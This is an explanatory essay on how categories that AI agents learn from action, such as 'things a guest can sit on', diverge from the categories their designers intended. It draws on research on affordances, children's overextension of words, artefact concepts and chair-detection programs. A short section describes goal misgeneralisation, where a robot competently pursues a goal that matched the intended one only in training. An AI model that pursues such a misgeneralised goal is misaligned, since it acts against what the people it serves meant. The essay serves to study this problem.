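# How concepts that AI agents learn from action generalise to the categories their designers intended

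## Concepts formed by acting, and the categories people mean

When an AI agent learns about objects by acting on them, it tends to group them by what it can do with them, such as things that roll or things that hold a person's weight. Its designers usually have a different grouping in mind, which they learned with their language and household habits and have seldom written down. The two groupings can match on every object in training and still differ on the first new one.

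Designers might train a household robot by rewarding it for finding guests somewhere to sit. The robot learns to do this well in rooms with dining chairs, stools and a small bench. Then, in a real house, it fetches a visitor a plastic storage crate from the hall. The crate is sturdy and about the right height, so the visitor can sit on it. The robot did nothing wrong in training, but a crate is not what its designers meant by a seat.

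### What a surface offers to a body

In *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of his 1979 book on visual perception, the psychologist James J. Gibson coined the noun "affordance" for what the robot has learned to recognise. An affordance is a possibility for action that a thing offers to an agent with a particular body and skills. According to Gibson, a surface affords support if it is nearly horizontal, nearly flat, large enough for the animal's size and rigid enough for its weight. If it is also knee-high above the ground, it affords sitting. Colour and texture are irrelevant, so a rock ledge qualifies as well as a couch. Gibson called anything with this layout "a seat in general", and treated stool, bench and chair as names for particular kinds. By that usage, the robot is right to treat the crate as a seat.

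The measurements are relative to a body. Knee-high is lower for a child than for an adult, and a hand that can grasp a five-inch cube is too small to grasp a ten-inch one. In the robot's case, two bodies matter. The guest's legs and weight determine whether the crate will do as a seat, and the robot's arm determines whether the robot can bring it. A stronger arm would let the robot offer a guest more things without changing anyone's idea of a seat.

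Gibson did not offer this as a theory of categories. Under the heading "To Perceive An Affordance Is Not To Classify An Object", he gave the example of a stone, which can serve as a missile, a paperweight, a bookend or a hammer without belonging to any one of those classes. He thought that what people call the stone made no difference to perceiving its uses. That seems right for an animal getting about in the world, but less adequate for a robot working for people who use the names and expect it to respect them.

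According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, most psychologists in Gibson's tradition regard affordances as features of the environment, not mental representations. An agent can therefore overlook an affordance that exists or act on one that doesn't. *Affordances in Robotic Tasks* (Ardón, Pairet and colleagues, 2020) describes Gaver's 1991 division of affordances into perceptible ones, hidden ones that exist but are not evident to the agent, and false ones, such as a placebo button that looks pressable but does nothing.

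In *To afford or not to afford*, Şahin, Çakmak and colleagues (2007) gave roboticists a widely used definition of affordance that they could program. They treat an affordance as an acquired relation between an effect and a pair made up of an entity and a behaviour, where applying the behaviour to the entity produces the effect. Ardón, Pairet and colleagues (2021), in *Building Affordance Relations for Robotic Agents*, found the same three elements (object, action, effect) across the psychological and robotic definitions they reviewed. Their example is a robot that has to make something roll and can choose a ball or an apple. The robot can apply the action to new objects if it stores the features that make things roll, but not if it stores only the labels "ball" and "apple". Designers want robots to learn features because that kind of learning generalises, but it also produces cases like the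 crate.

A program can find places to sit without first detecting or naming any furniture. *Understanding Human Context in 3D Scenes by Learning Spatial Affordances* (Piyathilaka and Kodagoda, 2019) quotes Gibson's passage about seats and describes a classifier based on the idea. The program moves a virtual human skeleton through a 3D scan of a room in steps of 10 centimetres, and at each position the classifier decides from the surrounding geometry whether the room supports the pose. The result is a map of where a person could sit, which would presumably include a crate of the right shape.

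### Two sets and the gaps between them

For the comparison with what people mean, it helps to treat both groupings as sets. Let *X* be all the objects the agent may encounter and let *a* be an action, here "bring this to a guest as a seat". The action-defined concept is the set

*A* = {*x* in *X* : doing *a* with *x* succeeds for this agent}.

"Succeeds" must be defined separately from "earns reward", or the set would change whenever someone adjusted the scoring. *What can I do here?* (2020), a paper on affordances in reinforcement learning, gives each action an *intent*, which maps the agent's present state to the distribution of states that ought to result. The action succeeds where the actual outcome is within a tolerance ε of the intended one. If ε is 1, every intent counts as satisfied and every state affords every action. For the robot, the intended outcome is a guest sitting down,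 and the designers must decide how much wobbling they will accept.

The intended category is a second set, *C*, containing the objects that the designers meant the agent to treat alike. The two sets can differ in two directions:

- **Overextension** concerns *A* \ *C*, the things on which the action succeeds although they lie outside the intended category. The crate is one. A sturdy coffee table is probably another.
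- **Underextension** concerns *C* \ *A*, the members of the intended category on which the action fails. An armchair too heavy for the robot to lift is a perfectly good seat that the robot will come to ignore.

Strictly, both words describe how the agent treats things, so the definitions assume that it has learned *A* accurately. Real agents also make mistakes about *A*. For example, a robot may offer a cardboard box that collapses, which is one of Gaver's false affordances. More practice under the same reward should correct this kind of mistake, because the robot loses the reward when the box collapses. That practice won't stop the robot from offering the crate, because the crate works and so earns the reward.

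Calling *A* a "concept" uses the word in a weak sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) gives three main views of what concepts are: mental representations, abilities, or abstract objects such as the meanings of words. On the second view, having the concept of a cat might amount to being able to tell cats from other things and to draw certain inferences about them. An action-defined concept requires even less, because it is just a way of sorting things, whatever inside the agent does the sorting.

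### How an agent comes to have such a concept

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward: say 1 when a guest sits down on what the robot brought, and 0 otherwise. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions, and the *value* of a state *s* under a policy π is the total reward the agent can expect from there onwards,

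*V*^π(*s*) = E[*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …],

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If guests sit on crates as readily as on chairs, and both are equally easy to carry, then standing next to a crate has the same value as standing next to a chair. Nothing in the reward separates them.

A robot cannot practise on every object, so it has to generalise, or apply what it learned from its training objects to new ones. Its policy usually runs on a neural network, which treats a new object like the training objects that share the features it relies on. Suppose that everything firm, flat and knee-high in the training rooms was also furniture made for sitting. The robot's successes then cannot show which of those two facts mattered. The designers may not find out until the robot meets a crate that is firm, flat and knee-high but was not made for sitting.

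*Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when an agent competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Researchers have produced it in simulated games. A robot that delivers the crate safely is competently doing the wrong job, whereas one that drops it on the stairs has simply failed. Whether the delivery counts as goal misgeneralisation depends on where the reward came from. If a scoring program gave reward whenever a guest sat down, it would have rewarded the crate delivery too, and the fault lies in the reward. If a person gave the scores and would have marked the delivery down had a crate appeared in training, the reward was sound and the robot generalised wrongly.

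Many robots learn at least part of their job without reward. A *vision-language-action model*, for example, is a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Developers typically start with a network that has already learned from pictures and text, then train it further on recordings of robots at work. Its training data therefore include the word "chair" as people use it, and the network may represent something close to the intended category, but the robot's movements may not depend on that representation.

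### The same error in children's speech

The term *overextension* comes from the study of child language. It means using a word for more things than adults do, as children do with some words between the ages of about one and two and a half. *Overextension in early language development* (Rescorla, 1980) followed six first-born children from around their first birthday until each had about 75 words, mainly through diaries in which their mothers recorded each new word and what the child applied it to. Five of the six used "ball" for other round things, including an apple, an egg, a wool pompom and a spherical water tank.

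The children overextended 149 of their combined 445 words (33 per cent) at least once. This count is generous, since it includes words that were overextended only once. The rate fell from 45 per cent for the children's first 25 words to 20 per cent for their last 25. Just over half of the 190 overextended uses stayed inside a broader adult category, such as "truck" for a bus. About a fifth were based on a likeness across categories, such as "comb" for a centipede. In most of the rest, the word named something connected with the object, as when a child said "doll" about the empty place in the crib where the doll usually lay.

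A few of these uses look much like the robot's. One boy called a hole in the sand and a folded-up beach chair "car", and sat in both as if to drive. Another child put a wastebasket on their head and said "hat". But such cases were rare. Rescorla could infer a single basis for 390 uses, including correct ones. Of these, 229 were based on perceptual similarity and only 13 on function without any similarity in appearance. Another 87 were based on similar actions, though many of those were correct uses of words for actions, like "tickle".

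These counts bear on an old dispute. As Gershkoff-Stowe and colleagues describe it, Clark argued in 1973 that children extend words by perceptual similarity, especially of shape, Nelson argued in 1974 that they do so by similarity of function, and later research cast doubt on both. Gibson went further than Nelson, holding that an infant notices what an object affords before its colour or form. Rescorla's figures concern word use, not perception, so they do not refute him, but they do suggest caution about the analogy between children and robots. The two can make the same kind of error for different reasons, and a child hears adults use the right word all day.

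### A wrong category, or too few words

*A computational theory of child overextension* (Ferreira Pinto and Xu, 2020) describes three explanations from earlier work for why children overextend words, for example by calling an apple a "ball". The child's categories may still be too coarse to separate apples from balls. The child may tell them apart but not yet have a word for apples, so "ball" is the best word available. Or the child may know the right word but fail to retrieve it in time.

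Coarse categories cannot fully explain why children overextend words. Rescorla saw children pick out a strawberry when asked for one and call it "apple" minutes later, and one child responded correctly to at least five vehicle names while calling them all "car". Naigles and Gelman (1995), in *Overextensions in comprehension and production revisited*, tested 99 children by naming an animal and recording which puppet they looked at. When the named animal was present, the children looked more at it, whether or not they had overextended its name in speech. When it was absent, they showed no preference after hearing "dog" or "cat" but did show one after "cow". Naigles and Gelman concluded that overextended speech does not reliably show what meanings a child has stored.

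Researchers interpret this experiment in two ways, and the odd result for "cow" is consistent with both. Bergelson and Aslin (2017) cite it as evidence that errors in speech need not reflect the child's understanding, and they describe the evidence for overextension as far more limited in comprehension than in production. Gershkoff-Stowe and colleagues cite it among findings of overextended comprehension, which would support the view that the child's meanings are incomplete.

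Ferreira Pinto and Xu showed that a single body of knowledge could produce both the good comprehension and the bad speech. In their model, a child who wants to refer to a thing *c* picks a word *w* from the vocabulary *V* with probability

*p*(*w* | *c*) = *p*(*c* | *w*) *p*(*w*) / Σ *p*(*c* | *w*′) *p*(*w*′), summing over every *w*′ in *V*.

*p*(*w*) is the word's frequency in speech between children and their carers, used as a proxy for how easily the word comes to mind. *p*(*c* | *w*) measures how well *c* fits the word. It shrinks as exp(−*d*²/*h*), where *d* is the distance between *c* and the word's usual referent, and *h* is the only parameter fitted to the data. The distance combines how far apart the two are in a taxonomy, how different they look as measured by an image-recognition network, and how weakly people associate them.

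They tested the model on 236 overextensions from eight earlier studies, with the correct word removed from the options. The child's word was among the model's top five in 55 per cent of cases, against 12 per cent for a frequency-only baseline. For comprehension, they kept the same similarities and the same *h* but had the model choose among the few objects in view, all equally likely at the outset. The model picked the right object about 92 per cent of the time even with a close rival present, but produced the right word for only 68 per cent of early-learned nouns and 30 per cent of late ones. It made fewer comprehension errors than real children do. It also has no term for what a child can do with an object, beyond what word association picks up, so it cannot show how much action contributes.

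The same competing explanations could account for the robot bringing a crate. The network may not distinguish crates from chairs. It may distinguish them while the policy ignores the difference, either because reward never depended on it or because the crate was the only thing within reach, much as "ball" may be the only word a child has. Or the robot may have mistaken the crate for a stool in poor light. The guest gets a crate in all three cases, but the repairs differ. The first case calls for training examples that teach the distinction, the second for a reward that depends on it, and the third for a better camera.

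Describing the robot as having "the concept of a sittable thing" doesn't settle what it has learned either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts Daniel Dennett's example of a chess computer whose program contains no representation with the content "it is good to get the queen out early", although it makes sense to say that the computer thinks so. Psychologists studying children had a second source of evidence, because they could watch where a child looked instead of listening to what the child said. A robot that only fetches things provides no second source unless its engineers build one or examine the network itself.

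## Writing down the intended category

The designers must define the intended category before anyone can measure how far the robot's grouping of seats is from it. Stating what membership depends on helps more than listing "chairs, stools and benches", because with only a list, whoever labels the test photographs must still decide whether a beanbag counts, or a deckchair folded against a wall.

### Four possible criteria

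A thing might count as a seat because of what a person can do with it, what its maker made it for, what people normally do with it, or what the person about to use it may do. For a dining chair all four agree, so it is easy to leave the choice unmade. Other household things divide them:

| Object | A guest could sit on it now | Made for sitting | People normally sit on it | Guests may sit on it |
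|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dining chair | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Storage crate | yes | no | no | yes |
| Glass coffee table | yes | no | no | no |
| Folding chair, folded | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Roped-off heirloom chair | yes | yes | no | no |
| Window ledge where visitors always sit | yes | no | yes | yes |

No two columns match. The robot that fetched the crate had learned something close to the first column, while its designers probably intended the second and last combined. The columns also differ in how stable they are. Hassanin, Khan and Tahtali (2018), in *Visual Affordance and Function Understanding*, distinguish an affordance, which depends on the actor, from a function, which they treat as a permanent property of the object, regardless of who uses it. They point out that a recognition program will still call a broken or occupied chair a chair, although a person cannot sit on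 it. The purpose a chair was made for stays the same, but whether a guest is able or allowed to sit on it can change within an hour.

The chair is an old example in AI of how hard such definitions are to write. In *Reasoning About the Functionality of Tools and Physical Artifacts*, Bicici and St. Amant (2003) compare two definitions. The first, "something that you can sit on", is too general because it covers the floor, food and other people. The second requires a sittable surface between a back and a legged support, not much taller than a person's legs. They consider it too specific because it leaves out overturned pails and rocks of the right shape. Adding more parts would not help, because function and structure do not correspond one to one. Bicici and St. Amant note that a person can hammer with a hammer, a screwdriver or even a shoe.

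Whether leaving out the rock is a fault depends on who wants to sit down. A guide robot that looked only for furniture would find a tired hiker nowhere to rest on a mountain. The action-defined concept is the right one here, so the designers should keep it and work on the robot's mistakes about which rocks will hold a person. The same is probably true for a robot that needs something firm to set a heavy pot on. Bicici and St. Amant make a similar point about someone who wants a chair to wedge a door shut, for whom similarity to other chairs is a poor guide. A written definition should therefore state the purpose and whose purpose it is.

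They also describe a way of working outwards from examples, taken from John Sowa's "egg-yolk" theory of word meaning, in which the yolk holds the central cases of a concept and the white holds the less similar ones. The program starts with some chairs, finds what they have in common and looks for other objects that share it. When it finds no more, it drops one of the defining characteristics and searches again. For the household robot, the order in which it drops characteristics would matter a great deal. It would find a stool if it dropped "has a back" first, and the crate if it dropped "made for sitting" first.

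### How people sort artefacts

Designers might hope to avoid the choice by relying on the ordinary word, assuming that words for artefacts classify things by function. Several psychologists proposed something like this in the 1980s. In their view, people may recognise a chair quickly by its looks, but its function is the core of the concept and settles doubtful cases.

Malt and Johnson (1989), in *Does Function Provide a Core for Artifact Concepts?*, used written descriptions to test whether having the right function is enough to make an object a member of a category. Volunteers first described the functions of common artefacts in enough detail to distinguish each from similar ones. After further checks, Malt and Johnson kept 12 categories, including boat, couch and sweater. For each, they described an object with the same function but unusual physical features. The unusual sweater was a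 rubber garment worn over a shirt for extra warmth, with buckles across the back and sleeves ending in gloves. Forty people rated whether each object belonged to its category, from 1 ("definitely is not") to 7 ("definitely is"), with 4 meaning "can't decide". Ordinary versions averaged 6.58 and unusual ones 4.35. Five of the 12 unusual versions scored below 4, so having the right function was not enough for membership.

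A further experiment, with 56 people, kept the normal appearance and changed what the thing was made for. One item was a wedge-shaped vessel with a sail, an anchor and wooden sides, made for collecting marine samples and fully mechanised, with nobody allowed on board. The average rating fell from 6.54 with the normal function to 5.17 with a related function and 4.67 with a bizarre one. Where the description ruled out the normal function, as with the sampling vessel, the average was 4.14, and seven of the 12 items were still above the midpoint. Malt and Johnson conclude that the normal function is not strictly necessary either. But 4.14 is close to "can't decide", so many of these people may have been hesitating rather than ignoring function.

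Malt and Johnson reject the objection that the experimenters defined the functions too narrowly and that a boat is really for carrying anything over water. They argue that a wider function no longer picks out the category. If a couch is "for people to sit on", then chairs and stools would also be couches. A reward for every guest who sits down encodes this same wide function.

An object's original purpose can outweigh its current use when people decide what kind of thing it is. In three experiments reported in *Developmental changes within the core of artifact concepts*, Matan and Carey (2001) told people about an object made for one purpose, such as making tea, and now used for another, such as watering flowers. They then asked whether it was a teapot or a watering can. Adults and six-year-olds went by the original purpose, and referred to the object's origin when they explained their choices.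 Four-year-olds did not go by the original purpose and almost never mentioned the object's origin, and their answers were affected by the order in which the story mentioned the two functions.

This is compatible with Malt and Johnson's results. The teapot question contrasted original purpose with present use, while Malt and Johnson's descriptions contrasted function with appearance. A person can rank original purpose above present use without ranking it above everything else. Original purpose is a difficult criterion for a robot because it lies in the object's past. The robot can learn it only from something that correlates with it, such as how the object looks or what people call it.

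### Categories made up for a goal

*Ad hoc categories* (Barsalou, 1983) describes categories that people put together to reach a goal, which may be the closest human counterpart to action-defined concepts. One example is "things to take from one's home during a fire", which includes children, the dog, the stereo and a blanket. These have little else in common, and each resembles many things outside the category. "Things to sit on" would be a similar case, and it is close to another of Barsalou's examples, "things that can be walked upon". But it may be too familiar to count as ad hoc, because Barsalou also required that most people do not usually think of the category.

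He found that ad hoc categories have better and worse examples, just as common ones do. Students rated how typical various items were of nine common categories, such as furniture, and nine ad hoc ones. Any two students' ratings correlated at about 0.50 for the common categories and 0.56 for the ad hoc ones, which is not a significant difference. Even a category with a simple criterion, such as things that can float, had better and worse examples. People asked for examples from memory also tended to name the typical members. The correlation between typicality ratings and how many people named an item was 0.80 for common categories and 0.66 for ad hoc ones. Designers who list seats from memory will probably list dining chairs and sofas, and leave out the borderline items that the robot is most likely to get wrong.

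Another of Barsalou's experiments suggests that examples may not be able to replace a written criterion. He gave students four items and asked which category they all belonged to. Half the students also read a short story about someone with a relevant goal. For the ad hoc categories, a set of 12 labels from students who had read the story contained slightly more than two distinct categories, compared with nearly six without the story. Students identified fruit, birds and sports easily with or without it. If people need to know the goal to tell what four examples have in common, a folder of photographs marked "correct" is unlikely to convey the designers' intention to a network.

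Some cases will stay undecided however carefully the designers write. When Barsalou had 12 students choose which items belonged to each category, they agreed almost completely on most items but split almost evenly on five of the eight he had picked as doubtful. The designers of a household robot would do well to list such items separately rather than force every beanbag into or out of the category, since a test measures very little when it counts arbitrary answers as errors.

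### Possible but not allowed

Permission is easy to forget because it often depends on the scene rather than the object. A considerate guest, for example, won't sit on a chair that has someone's purse on it. Chuang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Act Properly*, built a dataset called ADE-Affordance to capture cases like this. They started with ADE20K, a collection of photographs in which annotators had outlined and named the objects. Crowdworkers listed typical actions for 150 kinds of object, and from these the researchers chose sitting, running and grasping. Annotators then searched about 10,000 of the photographs for exceptions, which are objects that normally allow an action but on which a person should not or could not perform it in that scene.

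For each action, an object received one of seven labels. "Positive" means that a person can take the action, and "firmly negative" that nobody ever could with that kind of object. The other five give reasons for an exception:

- the object has lost some of its function;
- a physical obstacle is in the way;
- the action would be socially awkward;
- the action is socially forbidden;
- the action would harm the person or someone else.

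Annotators also wrote an explanation and a likely consequence for each exception. For example, grasping a purse that a woman is holding counts as socially forbidden because the purse is someone else's property, and the consequence might be jail.

For sitting, 52.2 per cent of the photographs contained at least one exception, and exceptions made up 23.2 per cent of the objects of kinds that people normally sit on. A robot that offered every chair-like object in these scenes would have been wrong nearly one time in four, sometimes for physical reasons and sometimes for social ones. The rate in a real house may well be different, since Chuang and colleagues chose photographs that were rich in relevant objects.

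Their model was a graph neural network, which represents the objects in a scene as linked points. Each object starts with a list of numbers describing its type and appearance, and the program links objects whose outlines touch. In each of three rounds, the network updates every object's numbers using information from its neighbours, so a chair's numbers can come to reflect the person sitting on it. The network then assigns one of the seven labels, and separate language networks generate the explanation and the consequence.

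Chuang and colleagues scored each method by averaging its accuracy on each label, so that rare labels counted as much as common ones. The table gives their results for sitting, first with all five exceptions merged into one and then with the full set.

| Method (sitting) | Three labels | Seven labels |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up the kind of object | 0.656 | 0.281 |
| Network without links between objects | 0.730 | 0.428 |
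| Network with links | 0.745 | 0.461 |
| Network with links, finding the objects itself | 0.280 | 0.162 |

The lookup method uses only the kind of object, for example that people sit on chairs and not on ceilings. It can never output an exception, so it could get at most two labels in seven right, or 0.286, and it scored just below that. The kind of object was therefore enough for almost everything except the cases where permission or circumstances mattered. The links between objects added only a little to the information the network already had from each object and the whole picture. The first three rows also relied on human outlines and names, and the score fell sharply when the program had to find the objects itself. These results are from 2017 and used an image network of that period, so they are a poor guide to what current models can do.

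The labels have remained more useful than the scores. The survey by Hassanin and colleagues, published a year later, lists social affordances as a separate type, contrasting sitting on an empty chair with opening a bag that a woman has left on the next one. The seven labels also show why a plain "no" is a poor annotation for an intended category. A robot can remove a pile of books from a chair, but it should not remove a purse left there to reserve the seat. If both chairs are labelled only "no", the robot cannot learn from the labels which object it may move.

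### The seat example in numbers

Suppose the designers define the category as furniture made for sitting that guests may use. They then sort 200 objects from several houses by this definition and separately check whether a guest could sit on each one in its current state.

| | A guest can sit on it now | A guest cannot sit on it now |
|---|---|---|
| In the intended category | 50 | 10 |
| Outside the intended category | 30 | 110 |

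The 30 non-members that people can sit on include the crate, a glass table and a roped-off heirloom chair. The ten members that nobody can sit on now are folded or upturned. The remaining 110 are things like lamps and curtains.

A robot with a concept defined purely by action accepts the 80 objects in the left-hand column. Of those, 50 belong to the intended category, so its *precision*, the share of accepted objects that are members, is 50/80, or 62.5 per cent. Its *recall*, the share of members that it accepts, is 50/60, or 83.3 per cent. It wrongly accepts 30 of the 140 non-members, about 21 per cent, and classifies 160 of the 200 objects as the definition does.

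Most of the robot's 80 per cent accuracy comes from objects that are easy to classify. The informative objects are the *distinguishing cases*, on which the action-defined concept and the intended category differ. There are 40 here, made up of 30 sittable non-members and ten unsittable members. The *overextension rate* is the share of distinguishing cases outside the intended category that the agent treats as members. For this robot it is 30 out of 30, or 100 per cent.

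If the designers add 300 more lamps and curtains to the test, the share of non-members that the robot wrongly accepts falls from 21 per cent to about 7, and its accuracy rises to 92 per cent, even though the robot has not changed. The overextension rate stays at 100 per cent.

The table can also show whether each part of the definition is needed. Suppose six of the 30 sittable non-members are chairs that guests may not use, and the other 24 were never made for sitting. If the definition were only "made for sitting", the category would contain 66 objects, including those six by mistake. Adding "that guests may use" removes them. But an heirloom chair without its rope may look like any other old chair, so the household has to tell the robot about it or mark it in a way the robot can detect.

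The robot is right not to offer a guest any of the ten folded or upturned chairs, but it should still classify them as seats, because it could unfold them or turn them over. It is simplest to keep two rules, one for what belongs to the category and another for what is ready to use. The robot should then offer the 50 objects that pass both, and recognise that the ten chairs would also pass once it had set them up.

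Before relying on any of these numbers, the designers could ask two or three people to sort the objects independently, using the written definition. Chuang and colleagues had three annotators label each test photograph because the judgements were partly subjective. If the sorters disagree about an object, the definition probably needs another clause, or the object belongs on the undecided list.

### Inferring a category from behaviour

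Some categories are hard to define. A family may agree on which chairs are for guests but be unable to explain how they know. A designer could instead name the category and trust the robot to understand the word. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue in *Concept Alignment* that sharing a word does not guarantee sharing a concept. They mention an image classifier that learned to apply the label "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf pictures. They also cite the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's example of a linguist who hears a speaker say "gavagai" while pointing towards a rabbit. No amount of pointing can tell the linguist whether the word means a rabbit or some undetached part of one. They think AI systems must share people's concepts before anyone can try to align the systems' values with people's.

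The other response is to infer the concept from what people do. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, had already worked out how this can go wrong in *inverse reinforcement learning*, where an observer infers the reward a person is pursuing from their actions. The usual method assumes that the person plans with an accurate picture *T* of what each action leads to. People often plan with a simplified picture, which Rane and colleagues call a *construal* and write as *T̃*. For example, someone may stand in a cycle lane without noticing that it is one, and an observer who assumes they have noticed will conclude that they want a bicycle to hit them.

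Their remedy is to infer the reward *R* and the construal together from the observed path ζ:

*P*(*R*, *T̃* | ζ) ∝ *P*(ζ | *R*, *T̃*) *P*(*R*, *T̃*).

The observer considers combinations of what the person might want and how the person might see the situation, and favours those that make the observed path likely. They also give an upper limit on how far apart the two methods can end up, measured by how well the resulting policies perform on the true task:

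gap ≤ γ |*R*|max / (1 − γ)² × max ‖*T* − *T̃*‖₁.

Here |*R*|max is the largest reward in absolute size, and the last term measures the greatest mismatch between the real consequences of an action and the person's beliefs about them. With γ at 0.9, the factor γ/(1 − γ)² is 90, and at 0.99 it is 9,900. So when later rewards count for a lot, even a small mismatch allows a large error, although the formula does not show that one will occur in any given case.

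Rane and colleagues tested this by simulating people walking through a grid to one of two goals, pink or yellow. Square blocks stood in the way, and some had passable notches that not everyone noticed. In the hardest scenario, the person preferred the pink goal but had not noticed the notches. The person could reach pink without them in only one of three grids, and so went to yellow in the other two. The method that inferred only rewards confidently inferred a preference for yellow. The joint method correctly inferred a preference for pink.

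They then showed the same paths to 100 human participants and asked them to judge, true or false, whether each simulated person had realised that they could walk through notches and whether that person preferred pink. In the hardest scenario, 70 per cent got the preference right, compared with 98 or 99 per cent in the other three. The participants' average answers about preference correlated at 0.97 with the joint method and 0.76 with the reward-only method, but those correlations are based on only four scenarios. Because the instructions had told participants that people might not be paying attention to the notches, the experiment shows that people can take another person's construal into account when prompted, but not that they do so unprompted. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that they knew in advance which feature the construal depended on, and that real settings have countless more features.

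The method needs some care when applied to seats. Suppose the robot watches a host bring guests dining chairs and never the crate. If it assumes that the host has considered every sittable thing in the house, it will infer that the host has something against crates. Joint inference allows another explanation, that the crate never occurred to the host as a seat. But the robot might then reason that the host wants guests seated and merely overlooked the crate, like the walker who missed the notch, and conclude that it should bring the crate. In the grid, the true layout was the standard and the simplified picture fell short of it, but the host's narrower grouping of seats may itself be the standard. The robot cannot tell whether the grouping is a standard or a limitation by watching the host carry chairs, but it could point to the crate and ask.

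## How far sittability alone picks out chairs

Since about 1990, engineers have built programs that recognise a chair by whether a person could sit on it. Their results show what a definition by function admits and misses. The builders of the early programs wrote the function in by hand or simulated it, and the programs did not learn from reward. Some of the errors therefore come from the definition itself and would remain in an agent that had learned it perfectly.

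### Measuring the shape

In 1991, Louise Stark and Kevin Bowyer published a program that stored no model of any particular chair. It received the faces and corners of a solid object at its real size and tested whether the object had what a sitter needs. For an ordinary chair, the program worked roughly as follows:

1. It looked for a surface, or a group of level surfaces, about as wide and deep as a seat.
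2. It turned the object until that surface was level and checked that the height suited a person.
3. It checked for room above the surface for a torso and in front of it for legs.
4. It checked that the object would stand steadily. The centre of mass had to lie above the area between the points touching the floor, and stay there when a person's weight pressed on different parts of the seat.

The limits on size and height came from published ergonomic data. Further tests for back and arm supports picked out straight-backed chairs and armchairs. Lounge chairs, high chairs and kneeling chairs each had a separate definition.

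The people who designed the 101 test objects labelled them by intuition, 38 as chairs and 63 as other things. The program accepted 37 of the 38 chairs. It missed the other because it could not find a continuous surface of the right size. It also accepted 17 of the 63 other objects, or 27 per cent. One was a rubbish bin, which a person could turn over and sit on. Stark and Bowyer called these results counter-intuitive, which seems fair because all 17 objects met their definition of a chair.

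They suggested that a later version could ask a user whether the structural differences between accepted objects affected their function. That might separate a stool from an armchair, but it would be less likely to separate a stool from an upturned bin, because those two differ mostly in what their makers intended.

### Simulating the sitter

*What Makes a Chair a Chair?* (Grabner, Gall and Van Gool, 2011) replaced the list of tests with an imagined person. Its program tries a sitting figure at different places in a 3D scan and maps its confidence that someone could sit at each one. According to *Put the Bear on the Chair!* (2021), the program calculates the fit from the distances between the figure's surface and the object's, and from where the two surfaces intersect. Piyathilaka and Kodagoda later used a virtual skeleton on a similar principle.

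Grabner and colleagues report that their detector needed only a few chairs for training and then generalised very well to benches and sofas. They present this as an advantage over detectors that rely on appearance. It is an advantage for a robot seating guests, but if someone asked for a chair, a bench is a false positive. Whether the detector generalised well or overextended the concept therefore depends on the category its designer intended, which the detector has no access to. Grabner and colleagues proposed function as a cue to complement appearance, not to be used alone.

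In *Predicting Object Functionality Using Physical Simulations* (2013), Hinkle and Olson used small simulated spheres instead of a sitter. They pointed out that most robots cannot sit, so a robot that learns only from its own actions will never discover that a chair would make a good seat for a person. Their program drops the spheres onto a scan of the object and lets them roll until they settle or fall off, stopping when 50 in a row have failed to stay on. Cups fill up, tables collect a flat layer, and chairs collect a slope that rises from the front of the seat towards the back. The program divides the space into cubes, counts the spheres in each and compares the counts with those of labelled examples, giving more weight to the closest matches.

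Hinkle and Olson tested this on 200 computer models, of which 40 were sittable, 40 were table-like, 30 were drinking vessels and the rest were other household objects. They scored the results by *F-measure*, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*) and is low if either is low. Tables scored 0.85, drinking vessels 0.80 and sittable objects only 0.74. Bar stools were hard to classify because they are as tall as tables and have no backs. The program often misclassified filing cabinets and counters as tables, and vases and shoes as drinking vessels. A person could work at a counter or drink from a vase, but Hinkle and Olson had labelled each object only by its primary function. They acknowledged that this was somewhat subjective, since people do sit on tables.

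Wu, Misra and Chirikjian (2019), in *Is That a Chair?*, brought the sitter back and added physics. They define a chair as an object that can stand on a flat surface so that "a typical human" can sit on it stably above the ground, with the torso more or less upright. Their program first drops the object in many orientations to find the positions in which it comes to rest. For each of these, it then drops a limp, jointed body onto the object 54 times, from three starting points in each of 18 directions. A drop counts as a correct sitting if the joints end up close to a reference posture, the trunk is upright and the thighs level, the height is within limits, and the object touches both thighs and either the chest or the head. The program then gives the most promising resting position a quality score,

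*S* = *N* *H*² / (*J* *L*),

where *N* is the number of correct sittings, *H* is their average height, and *J* and *L* measure how far the joints and the body parts deviate from the reference posture. The object is a chair if *N* or *S* is high enough, provided that *S* is not too low for the number of sittings.

Wu and colleagues set all the thresholds using 30 chairs and tested the program on 300 other models in random orientations. It classified 97.0 per cent correctly. Two neural networks trained on thousands of models to recognise objects by appearance scored 83.0 and 86.3 per cent, but they reached 99.3 and 99.0 per cent when every object was upright. The sitting simulation was therefore much more accurate when furniture could be overturned, but the results do not suggest that function is a better guide than appearance to which upright objects are chairs.

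The dataset listed 100 of the 300 models as chairs, but one of these had no seat and another had only two legs. Volunteers judged that nobody could sit on either, and Wu and colleagues relabelled both as non-chairs. Their program also classified both as non-chairs, while the appearance networks classified them as chairs when they were upright. With the original labels, the program's accuracy would have been almost the same, at 96.3 per cent. But by relabelling the two objects, Wu and colleagues assumed that sittability decides what a chair is. The adults in Matan and Carey's experiments, who went by what an object was made for, might have called the seatless one a broken chair.

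Three of the four programs classified separate objects, so the table compares their errors. The second row comes from a single trial with 85 training examples, and the third is calculated from the accuracy, precision and recall that Wu and colleagues report.

| Program | Chairs or seats accepted | Other objects accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric tests (1991) | 37 of 38 | 17 of 63 |
| Falling spheres (2013) | 18 of 22 | 6 of 78 |
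| Falling body (2019) | 94 of 98 | 5 of 202 |

The share of other objects accepted falls from 27 per cent to about 8 and then to 2.5. These rates depend on how many of the other objects could seat anyone, as the extra lamps and curtains showed in the 200-object example, so the fall does not show that sittability has become a better definition of a chair. A detail of the simulation also improved the 2019 program's result. The program's written definition does not mention a back, but the simulated body is limp and needs something to lean on, and the program requires contact with the chest or head. It would presumably reject the storage crate for lacking a back, but it would also reject a good stool.

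### Which errors more data would remove

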